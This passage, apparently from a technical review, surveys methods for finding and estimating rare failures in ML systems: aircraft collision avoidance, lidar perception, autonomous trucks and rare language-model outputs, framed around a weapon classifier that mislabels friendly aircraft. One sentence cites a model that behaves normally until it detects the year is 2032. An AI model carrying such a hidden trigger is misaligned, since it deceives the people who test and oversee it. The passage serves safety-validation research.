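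1. Starting at the first time step, follow the seed with the best average reward so far, plus a bonus for seeds it has seldom tried.
2. Now and then, add a new random seed to the tree instead. After 100 visits to one point, the settings in the aircraft tests allow about 25 seeds there.
3. On reaching a point outside the tree, finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the run's total reward to update the averages of the seeds on the path through the tree.

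Random seeds produce disturbances at their nominal rates, so without a distance term the search is hardly more likely than random testing to find a first failure. In the four-second example, 2,000 random runs have about a 6% chance of including a failure.

With miss distance and 2,000 iterations per encounter, the search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In the other 82, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed it. In a separate study of three-aircraft encounters, the search found near-collisions in 25%. These figures are not failure probabilities, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble. Random search found far fewer near-collisions in the same computing time.

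Some of the failures were useful to the developers. In one three-aircraft encounter, ACAS X told all the pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew that the system's pairwise messages could cause this. Other failures mattered less. Lee and colleagues considered one encounter, with a fast turn and a steep descent, very unlikely in operation, yet its probability density was about 12 times that of another near-collision they describe in detail. The ranking of failures by likelihood depends on how well the model represents real pilots.

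The 2018 paper also describes a version for comparing two systems, which would suit a retrained classifier. The search runs a simulation of each system with the same seeds and gives a reward when the new system fails but the old one stays safe. The reward also subtracts the new system's miss distance and adds the old one's. A tester could use the two classifiers' margins in the same way to look for approaches that only the new version gets wrong.

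### Lidar in simulated rain

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, used the reward without a distance term. They tested the perception software of a self-driving car, which receives measurements from lidar, a sensor that scans its surroundings with laser beams and returns a cloud of points. The software has three parts:

- PointPillars, a neural network, finds vehicles in each point cloud and draws a box around each.
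- AB3DMOT, a tracker, links the boxes over time and estimates each vehicle's position and speed.
- CoverNet, another neural network, predicts where each vehicle will go by choosing from a fixed set of paths.

The test data were 123 scenes of real driving in clear weather, each 20 seconds long. A program called LISA added rain to the recordings. Given a rain rate in millimetres per hour, it removes some points, shifts others and adds false reflections from raindrops, all at random according to a physical model. Delecki and colleagues modified LISA to accept a seed and to report the log-likelihood of the rain it produced. The reward depended only on this log-likelihood and whether the run had failed.

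A run failed if the tracker's estimate of a vehicle's position was more than 2 metres off or it lost the vehicle altogether. It also failed if all five of CoverNet's most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Errors that occurred without rain did not count. The tree search had up to 2,000 iterations per scene, and random search had the same number. The table gives the share of scenes in which each found at least one failure:

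| Failures counted | Rain rates (mm/h) | Stress testing | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and prediction | 20, 30 and 40 | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Tracking and prediction | 5, 10 and 15 | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Prediction only | 5, 10 and 15 | 29.3% | 21.9% |

All the failures in the first two rows were tracking failures, because the rain disrupted tracking before a prediction could go wrong. The authors therefore ran a separate search for prediction failures. In one of them, a car pulling straight ahead at a traffic light appeared to be turning into the test car's lane, which could have made the test car brake unnecessarily.

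The gap in heavy rain is too large to be chance. The gap for prediction failures could be chance, since it is nine scenes out of 123, or about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Stress testing also took longer, about 90 minutes per scene compared with 60.

It is less clear why stress testing did so much better in heavy rain. Delecki and colleagues say that the search learned to maximise its reward, but until the first failure that reward depends only on likelihood. Perhaps the rain that scored as more likely also happened to cause more errors. In any case, failures were common enough for random search to find one in a quarter of the scenes. The same search would have far fewer failures to learn from if it were testing a weapon that mislabels one friendly aircraft in 32,000.

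The study could also have used graded quantities, with the position error measured against the 2-metre limit and the prediction error against the 15-metre limit. A tester looking for a wrong label could replace both failure definitions with "the track carries the label missile for 20 seconds" and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. The search would run, but the tester couldn't predict from these results how often it would succeed.

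### A baseline that deletes points from the vehicles

Delecki and colleagues compared stress testing with an adversarial attack, Iterative Salience Occlusion, which found failures in 69.1% of the scenes. The attack uses the detector's internals to find the points the detector relies on most, then deletes them until the detector misclassifies a vehicle. To limit computation, they allowed it to delete only points on the vehicles, in at most 100 rounds per time step, but it still took about 200 minutes per scene.

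The attack's objective doesn't favour likely disturbances, so a developer can't tell which of its failures to expect on the road. Its higher figure is therefore not a better result, though an opponent who can choose disturbances is a separate problem. The attack shows that the detector fails when someone removes the points it needs, which is hardly surprising and reveals little about the effect of rain. On average, the attack removed 8.1% of the points on the vehicle involved in the failure. The heavy rain found by stress testing removed only 0.04%, although it altered far more of the scene as a whole.

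The attack also found no prediction failures. It usually made the detector miss the vehicle, so the tracker had no track and CoverNet had nothing to predict. In a weapon, the equivalent detection failure would make an aircraft disappear from the display. That would not be a wrong-class engagement, which requires the weapon to keep tracking the aircraft under the wrong label.

A test on a single vehicle shows the difference more clearly. The disturbance removed each lidar point on the vehicle independently with probability 0.1. The attack deleted 112 points, some at every time step, and the vehicle was never detected. Stress testing deleted only 15, all at the third time step. The software then estimated the vehicle's heading almost 180 degrees wrong and predicted that it would drive the opposite way. In the invented missile criteria of the Patriot section, such an error would make an aircraft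 flying away from the battery appear to be flying straight toward it.

The probability of deleting a particular set of n points out of m is 0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ, so each extra deletion makes the pattern nine times less likely. Over the same observations, a pattern with 112 deletions is about 10⁹² times less likely than one with 15.

### Why the most likely failure can be unusual

The 15-point failure removes no points at the first two time steps, although the model removes a tenth of them on average. If the vehicle returned 100 points per step, the chance of losing none at one step would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, and the chance of losing none at both steps would be about one in 1.4 billion.

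Even so, it may be the most likely failure. The pattern with no missing points is more probable than any other single pattern, but far more patterns have about ten missing points, so one of those almost always occurs. Similarly, the most likely failure in the four-second example is four disturbances of exactly 2, but failures in use would look more like 2.9, 1.1, 2.6 and 1.6. The most likely failure becomes less like a typical one as the run gets longer.

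The most likely failure is useful to a developer because it leaves out disturbances that didn't contribute to the error. But to estimate how often a system fails, the tester needs samples from the whole failure distribution.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators, can learn to produce such samples. During training, the program adds random noise to each example in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse the steps. It can then turn fresh noise into new examples. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues trained a diffusion model on sequences of disturbances. The model also takes a robustness value as input, so a tester can request disturbances that should bring the system to a given distance from failure.

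A mature system provides too few failures to train on directly, so the method approaches them in stages:

1. Draw disturbances from the nominal distribution, simulate them, record the robustness of each run and train the model on the results.
2. Set a threshold that the worst half of the runs fall below, or the worst 30% on harder problems.
3. Ask the model for disturbances with robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
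4. Simulate those disturbances, record the robustness they actually produce and lower the threshold accordingly.
5. Add the runs to the record and retrain the model on the low-robustness part of it. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

The threshold serves the same purpose as the levels in multilevel splitting, so this method also needs a score that can rank correct runs. The tester could use the method unchanged with the sign-reversed logit margin as the score.

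Delecki and colleagues compared it with adaptive stress testing and a cross-entropy method on five simulated problems. In one, a spacecraft fails if it lands outside its pad, which happens in about one run in 1.8 million. In another, an automatic system has to pull an F-16 fighter out of a dive. The disturbances were errors in what each system observed, described by 400 numbers per run for the lander and 1,200 for the F-16. Each method was allowed 100,000 simulations for each of these two problems.

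To measure coverage, they collected 1,000 real failures by random testing and drew a neighbourhood around each, reaching to its fifth-nearest real failure. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated sample. The figures are averages over five repetitions:

| Problem | Method | Runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion | 67% | 0.88 |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 |
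| Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 0.98 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.34 |

On the lander, stress testing produced the most failures, but they were nearly all alike. Low coverage is expected because the method aims to find a single most likely failure. On the F-16, its results varied so much between repetitions that some must have found almost no failures and others almost only failures.

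Checking coverage this way for the lander took two billion random simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. The check still matters because, after the first batch, the method relies on what the model has learned about the nominal distribution, and errors can build up from one round to the next.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports similar results for sensor noise that causes collisions between cars. Up to 21.34% of the diffusion model's samples led to a collision. The cross-entropy method matched or beat the diffusion model's failure rate in only one scenario, where it produced too few failures of two common kinds and too many of a rare one. Estimating a failure probability from those samples would require weighting them to correct the proportions.

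### Both methods on a commercial truck

Most tests of these methods used simple driver models, which fail often. In July 2026, researchers from Stanford and Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, published *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial on a commercial truck's driving software in simulation. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A failure is a collision between the two.

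Both methods had a graded measure to follow, the smallest distance between the truck and the nearest vehicle during the run. The stress-testing reward subtracted a multiple of it from the score of every run without a collision, and the diffusion method used it as the robustness. After 1,000 training runs for each method, the final results were as follows:

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
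|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | none | none |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

Random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, so its true collision rate is probably below 0.15%. The diffusion method's rate is at least 20 times that, but still far below the 67% to 69% it reached on the lander and the F-16, where it had 100 times as many simulations to learn from. A simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of random runs in the same kind of test, so results from such models are a poor guide to how hard it is to find a failure in commercial software.

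Adaptive stress testing found less likely failures than the diffusion method, although its purpose is to find the most likely one. The comparison is rough because each log-probability is a sum up to the moment of collision, and the runs differ in length. Still, the agent clearly did more than it had to. A collision required errors that made the other vehicle appear further left than it was, but the agent first shifted its perceived position to the right, for no apparent benefit. Warner and colleagues also found that the agent's failures mostly followed a single pattern, though a reliable one. When they moved the cut-in point 5 metres in either direction, the trained agent caused a collision in all 200 runs.

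The diffusion method's 300 runs included nine collisions and ten near misses. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the collisions. The paper attributes the other five to the driving software. A tester who counted only collisions would have overlooked the near misses and treated all nine collisions alike.

The log-probabilities also depend on the sensor error model. Its errors were not measured on a real sensor but set to the largest that a specification might allow, with a typical size that grows with distance, so that a sensor meeting the specification should do no worse. The likelihood of a failure under this model is not its likelihood on a real highway.

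The reward adds up a separate log-probability for each step, which treats a persistent error as a series of independent errors. Suppose a sensor reads one standard deviation too far left for 20 steps. If the errors at each step are independent, they lower the log-probability by 20 × ½ = 10 and make the run about 22,000 times less likely than one without errors. If the sensor is misaligned, the error occurs once and lowers the log-probability by only ½. The lasting radar clutter in the emergency-braking section is more like the misaligned sensor. A tester who modelled it as independent noise every second would rank a lasting "missile" label among the least likely failures, when it might be one of the most likely.

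## Rare outputs of language models: estimators checked against known probabilities

The likelihood of the truck's collisions depended on an assumed model of sensor errors, so a wrong failure probability could have come from that model or from the estimation method. Checking the method on its own requires a system, such as a small language model, whose disturbances follow an exact distribution and whose true failure probability has been measured.

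A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest case, outputs the token with the highest logit. The model outputting a particular token is therefore the same kind of event as the classifier outputting "missile". A token has a logit margin just as a class does, and the input text replaces the disturbance.

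### A benchmark with measured probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four estimators on models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight nominal distributions of input text, all of which draw each token independently of the others. One produces strings of hexadecimal digits, another produces random English words, and a third produces fragments of Python code that end in a colon.

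The researchers measured the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. For each distribution, they then chose 256 target tokens that the model had output at rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target. Random testing within that budget has a 48% chance of producing the most common of these targets at least once, and a 0.007% chance for the rarest.

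*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's shorter account of its study, gives two reasons for the work. A model in use receives far more inputs than it did in training, and the mix of inputs may change so that once-rare outputs become common. Both problems also apply to a weapon moved to a new region.

### Two samplers that follow the target's logit

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds a proposal distribution one position at a time. For each possible token at a position, it uses the model's gradient to approximate how much that token would raise the target's logit, and averages the result over many inputs. If this average is s, the method multiplies the token's nominal probability by exp(s/T), then rescales the probabilities at that position to sum to one. The tester chooses T, and a smaller T moves the proposal further from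 the nominal distribution.

Suppose, for illustration, that a position holds one of 16 equally likely hexadecimal digits, and T is 1:

| Digit | Nominal probability | Score s | exp(s) | Proposal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0625 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.340 | 0.18 |
| b | 0.0625 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.017 | 3.70 |
| each of the others | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 | 0.046 | 1.36 |

The importance weight of a whole input is the product of the weights at its positions. The scores are averages over inputs drawn from the proposal, so the method has to alternate between updating the scores and updating the proposal.

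ITGIS misses effects that depend on several tokens together. If the target comes out only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token raises its logit much on average, so the scores give little guidance. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring the entire input. Its proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

where M(x) is the target's logit for input x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule that splitting also uses.

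Both samplers measure progress by the target's logit alone. Suppose extra noise on a friendly aircraft's radar return raised the logit for "missile", the target, from 2.1 to 5.2 and the logit for "friendly aircraft" from 5.6 to 9.0. This would count as progress, although the margin of "missile" over "friendly aircraft" would have fallen from −3.5 to −3.8.

### Estimating from ordinary inputs

The other two methods run the model on random inputs and extrapolate from the results, without searching for an input that produces the target.

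Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton meant as a simple baseline, records the target's margin on each random input, fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates the probability of a margin above zero. GLD suits the first section's example, where the margin is exactly normal with mean −4 and standard deviation 1. From 1,000 ordinary runs, it would estimate the failure probability with a standard error of about 40% of the true value, even though 97% of such campaigns would contain no wrong label.

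But the result depends on the shape of the tail. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values more often. If the margin followed this distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, wrong labels would be about 56 times as common as the normal fit predicts.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the final activation, the vector of numbers a language model holds just before it computes its logits, for each random input. It then whitens these vectors, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread. It splits each whitened vector into a part that points in a direction favouring the target and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, any first part could have occurred with any remainder, so n recorded vectors yield n² combinations. With 65,536 vectors, that is 4.3 billion combinations,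 as many as the inputs used to measure the known probabilities. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target has the highest logit. Sorting the first parts allows QLD to count these without checking every combination.

The same idea works with a weapon classifier whose margin is a + b − 4, where a depends on the flight path and b on radar clutter. Here are four invented runs, none of which produces a wrong label:

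| Run | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Among the 16 combinations, only the flight path of run 1 with the clutter of run 2 exceeds 4, so the estimate is 1/16. This is too high if such clutter never occurs on such a path, and too low if the two tend to occur together. Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values together.

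Extrapolation gives a developer a probability but no failing run to replay and diagnose. It is appealing when a search is hopeless. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives its probability. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues for methods that use a model's internals, giving the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

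### Ranking the methods after a correction

To score an estimate e against the measured probability P, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

P/e − ln(P/e) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tenfold error counts the same for a common target as for a rare one. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned. The authors therefore replaced every estimate e with a·eᶜ + b, choosing the constants for each method and distribution to minimise the loss against the measured probabilities of all targets except the one being scored.

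After this correction, both importance samplers did better than QLD, and QLD did better than GLD, which barely beat the best constant guess. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent.

Besides turning zeros into b, the correction can remove a constant scaling error. If a method's estimates were always 500 times too high, setting a to 1/500 would remove the error completely. The ranking therefore shows how useful each method would be to someone who already had measured probabilities for similar targets, whereas a weapon tester would have only the raw estimate.

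### Why a search through text returns zero

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) repeated the comparison without the correction. For the rarest targets, both importance samplers often found no input that produced the token. An importance-sampling estimate is a weighted count of such inputs, so in those cases the estimate was exactly zero.

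In text, replacing a token changes the logits in a jump, so there may be no series of small improvements from a near miss to a success.

A search can find some failures and still miss others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

### Splitting inside the network

Alignment Research Center noted that multilevel splitting, as Webb and colleagues used it for images, would still have to search for inputs that produce the target. Parulekar and Liu avoid that search by applying splitting to the final activation, which has 512 coordinates in these models. Activations can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and they are all the network needs to compute its logits. The method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), works as follows:

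1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the activations and whiten them.
2. Fit a probability distribution π to the whitened activations.
3. Apply splitting to 2,000 of the recorded activations, with the target's logit margin as the score. Keep the 40% with the highest margins at each level and move each copy 900 times.

Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels and 41 million moves. Each move requires running only the last step of the network, which takes far less compute than running the whole model. Even so, the method takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD, and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers.

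Each proposed move takes an activation u to

u′ = u + h ∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ

where h is a step size and ξ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The middle term pulls the activation towards values that are common under π. The rising levels lead the population towards the target, and the pull keeps it close to activations that the model plausibly produces.

The method therefore estimates the target's probability under π, which may differ from its probability under real inputs. Parulekar and Liu assume that the whitened coordinates are independent and that each follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Independence is an approximation, as in QLD, although a tester can inspect this distribution and replace it.

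To see how much the tail matters, they changed it for 12 targets in each of three input distributions. On the hexadecimal strings, these shares of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Assumed distribution of each coordinate | Far too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

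On the other two input distributions, the choice made little difference. The 8% fell to zero with a version of the five-degree distribution in which several coordinates can be extreme together, but that 8% was one target out of 12.

The usual checks on the sampler did not reveal these errors. It accepted about 57% of its moves, as intended, even in runs whose estimates were far too low. In the runs examined, scores became nearly independent within about 13 moves, a small part of the 900. Repeated runs also agreed with each other, typically to within about 26%. Yet the error varied between targets by a factor of about 5 in the best setting and over 1,000 in the worst. A weapon tester who got the same answer from five repeated runs would therefore know that the sampler was consistent, but not whether the estimate was accurate.

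### Splitting real runs

Splitting can work on the real process as it runs, so it doesn't need a fitted distribution. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues apply it to language models that choose each token at random. The input stays fixed, and the rare event is a property of the whole response, such as toxicity in a story. They generate many responses in parallel, pause at intervals and give more continuations to those that seem more likely to end in the event.

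A weapon test using this method might start with eight simulated approaches, each with a weight of 1/8. After ten seconds, one has a high margin for "missile" and the other seven look normal. The tester continues with four copies of the high-margin run, each with a weight of 1/32, and four runs drawn at random from the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32, so the weights still add up to one. If one of the four copies ends in an engagement and no other run does, the estimated probability is 1/32.

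Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever signal the tester uses to group the runs. A misleading signal makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shift its average, whereas a wrong distribution of activations does. The estimate can still be zero in any one campaign. The tester must also be able to copy a half-finished run and continue it with fresh random disturbances. Many simulators allow this, but a recording of a real flight doesn't.

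### A loss that stays finite at zero

To compare raw estimates, including zeros, Parulekar and Liu introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. With P as the measured probability, it is

P^(α−2) × ∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt

where the integral runs from P to the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the relative cost of errors in the two directions. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. A larger α makes underestimates more expensive, and with α = 2 and ε = 0 the formula reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss.

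For a target with a probability of one in 10 million, and the values of ε that the authors used, the losses are:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| Zero | 334 | 303,000 |

The loss for an estimate of zero depends almost entirely on ε, so the choice of ε partly determines the scores of methods that often return zero. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. Their comparison between QLD and splitting changed little, but the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew.

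### Why the ranking reverses

These are the average losses over the eight input distributions:

| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

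Wu and Hilton's two best methods now come last, mainly because of their zero estimates. Parulekar and Liu also found that QLD's public code wrongly rejected some borderline cases, and correcting this improved QLD's results.

Splitting has the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates carry equal penalties, although it only ties with QLD on the two-layer model. The hexadecimal strings cause the tie; without them, the averages would be 19 for splitting and 52 for QLD. When underestimates carry the larger penalty, QLD is better on all three models.

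The reversal occurs because QLD tends to overestimate, while splitting is closer to the truth overall but occasionally far too low. Consider two invented estimators for the one-in-10-million target. The first is always 30 times too high, while the second is exactly right in 49 of 50 cases and 1,000 times too low in the other. Their average losses are 7.3 and 1.2 with α = 1.5, so the second is better, but 2.4 and 19.8 with α = 2, so the first is better.

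A tester could get most of that protection by applying a safety factor. Multiplying the second estimator's results by 30 would reduce its average loss at α = 2 from 19.8 to about 3.0. QLD's advantage may likewise come more from conservative estimates than from better information about the targets.

Underestimating the rate of wrong-class engagements could put a dangerous weapon into service, so a large α seems appropriate. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6, together with extra weight on the rarest events. But if an estimate is hundreds of times too high, a commander may switch off a system that would have stopped real missiles.

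### Errors in the measured probabilities

Even 4.3 billion inputs are too few to measure the rarest probabilities well. A target with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. At one in 100 million, the error is 15%. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), a study of how often phrases occur in generated text, restricts its main comparison to targets with at least 25 expected occurrences, which keeps the relative error to at most 20%. By that standard, Wu and Hilton's probabilities are reliable down to about six in a billion.

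Parulekar and Liu checked whether this noise affected their ranking by grouping the targets by how often they had occurred. These are the losses for the two-layer model with α = 1.5:

| Occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 108 | 18 |
| 20 to 49 | 76 | 17 |
| 50 to 199 | 51 | 21 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 36 | 28 |
| 2,000 or more | 15 | 89 |

Splitting keeps its advantage among rare targets with reasonably reliable measurements, such as those with 50 to 199 occurrences, but it does worse than QLD on the most common ones. Noise of 48% is also small compared with the estimators' errors. A loss of 108 corresponds to an estimate about 3,100 times too high, and even a loss of 18 corresponds to an error by a factor of about 120 in either direction. A few very bad estimates can raise the average loss considerably, so a typical error may be smaller.

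### From tokens to aircraft

Wu and Hilton knew the exact probability of every input, which a weapon tester would not. The importance samplers need these probabilities to compute their weights, and ITGIS also requires the tokens to be independent of one another, which successive radar measurements often are not. GLD and QLD need only a sample of inputs and the network's internal values, so a tester could apply them to recorded radar data without specifying a distribution. The recordings would still have to represent the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

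A larger classifier may behave differently. The biggest model in these experiments had four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their assumed distribution of activations fits modern networks. Splitting on activations may also reach activation values that no text or radar return could produce.

The event was also much simpler than an engagement because it consisted of one token. A weapon may fire only after a label has lasted 20 seconds, so the tester would need a score for the whole sequence. These methods also cover only the network, so their estimates leave out a track swap, a failed transponder or a crew's decision to fire. The Alignment Research Center concedes that a developer could block a single dangerous token with a filter, but that wouldn't work for a weapon that must stop missiles, because it needs the label "missile".

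Wu and Hilton's way of checking estimates would be possible for a weapon's classifier but not for a full simulation. Running 4.3 billion inputs at 10 milliseconds each would take about 500 days on one processor, or five days on a hundred. Simulating that many engagements at one minute each would take more than 8,000 years on one processor.

An easier check would use the classifier's more common errors, such as labelling friendly aircraft as hostile, because random testing can measure their rate. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 for the same reason. An estimator that failed this check would be unsuitable for rarer errors, but one that passed might still be inaccurate on them. On the two-layer model, QLD's loss corresponds to overestimating the probability by a factor of about 90 for the most common targets and about 3,100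 for the rarest.

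## Invalid, unlikely and missed failures in surrogate-guided search

In the language-model experiments, failures were unambiguous because the model either output the target token or did not. A search that alters pictures or radar returns can change the object itself and then report a correct label as wrong. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often this happens with five programs that generate test pictures for image classifiers.

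Each program starts with a picture of a known class and changes it until the classifier gives another label. The starting pictures in this study showed a handwritten 5, a 5 photographed on a house, or a pizza. The programs count every new label as an error, on the assumption that their changes don't alter the true class. To check this assumption, Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each picture and either chose a class or answered that none fit. Riccio and Tonella counted a picture as valid if both people chose a class, and discarded pictures on which the two disagreed.

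In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of pictures that were valid. The second is the percentage of valid pictures in which people still saw the original class:

| Program | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness, or patches of pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding faint noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
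| Sinvad | The numbers from which a generative network draws the picture | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative network | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

The problem is clearest in Sinvad's house-number pictures. The two assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 pictures and found 67 of those valid, but only about six still showed a 5. In one of the others, people saw a 1. If the classifier also labelled it a 1, it was correct, and the reported error was a false alarm. A search that tries to lower the classifier's score for "5" will often produce a different digit, because that is an easy way to lower the score.

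The figures for house numbers may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the originals are small and blurred and the assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of the generated pictures. The pizza results come from just 20 pictures per program.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validity checks. Both use a neural network trained to reconstruct the classifier's training pictures, and reject any new picture it reconstructs badly. Their results matched human judgments 78% of the time, but neither checks the label. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, since a clear 1 looks as much like the training data as a clear 5. They also accepted all of Sinvad's pizza pictures, although human judges rated two in five of the ones the judges agreed on as meaningless.

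### A friendly aircraft that flies like a missile

A search that raises the logit for "missile" can go wrong in the same way. If speed and descent have no limits, the search could produce a track at 1,200 metres per second in a 70-degree dive. The simulator still records the object as a friendly aircraft, because the tester created it as one, so the run counts as a wrong-class engagement. But no friendly aircraft flies like that, and the classifier should call the object a missile. An automatic check trained on radar data might well accept the track because it resembles a real missile's.

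The comparison with pictures is limited because a picture of a 5 that has come to look like a 1 is now a picture of a 1, while a friendly aircraft on a missile-like path still has a crew on board. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but shooting it down was still a failure. A tester should therefore ask whether a friendly aircraft could have produced the measurements, not what they look like. Published flight limits are enough to check this for speed and descent, but for the radar return the tester would need recordings of real aircraft from many angles.

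### Checking by people

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, put a person inside the search. Their tool, AdaVision, works in rounds:

1. The user describes a group of pictures in words, such as "stop sign".
2. The tool retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion taken from the web and runs the classifier on them.
3. The user marks some of the results as pass, fail or off-topic. Off-topic includes pictures that would be unrealistic in the intended application.
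4. The next round looks for pictures that match the description and also resemble the failures.

AdaVision retrieves pictures without altering them, so it can't turn one object into another. The third step removes invalid pictures before they influence the search. Forty people with training in machine learning tried it on strong commercial and research models and found nearly twice as many failures as with a version that searched by the description alone. For example, they found that an object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

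Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's groups with those of Domino, a program that clusters a classifier's errors and describes each cluster automatically. They collected new pictures to match each description and counted one large classifier's errors on them. The classifier failed on 28.5% of the pictures for AdaVision's groups and on 7% to 9% of those for Domino's. These figures exclude Domino's descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the right object, which were a third of the descriptions from one version of Domino and over 60% from the other.

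Neither figure is a failure rate in use, because pictures on the web don't follow the nominal distribution of any particular system. The method also needs people who can recognise the object, and Gao and colleagues warn that their picture collection may not suit specialised fields such as satellite imagery. Few people can tell an aircraft from a missile from a radar return alone, but pilots and radar specialists could still judge whether an aircraft would ever fly a given path. A search typically reports dozens of failures, so these experts could review every one.

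### Three faults and their remedies

Removing invalid inputs leaves two other ways in which a search guided by a surrogate can mislead the tester:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The input is invalid | A "friendly aircraft" in a 70-degree dive at 1,200 metres per second | Restrict the search to what the object can do, and have experts review the failures |
| The input is valid but very unlikely | A disturbance of x = 9 in the running example | Include the nominal probability in the objective |
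| The surrogate does not respond to a likely failure | A track swap | Also test without the surrogate |

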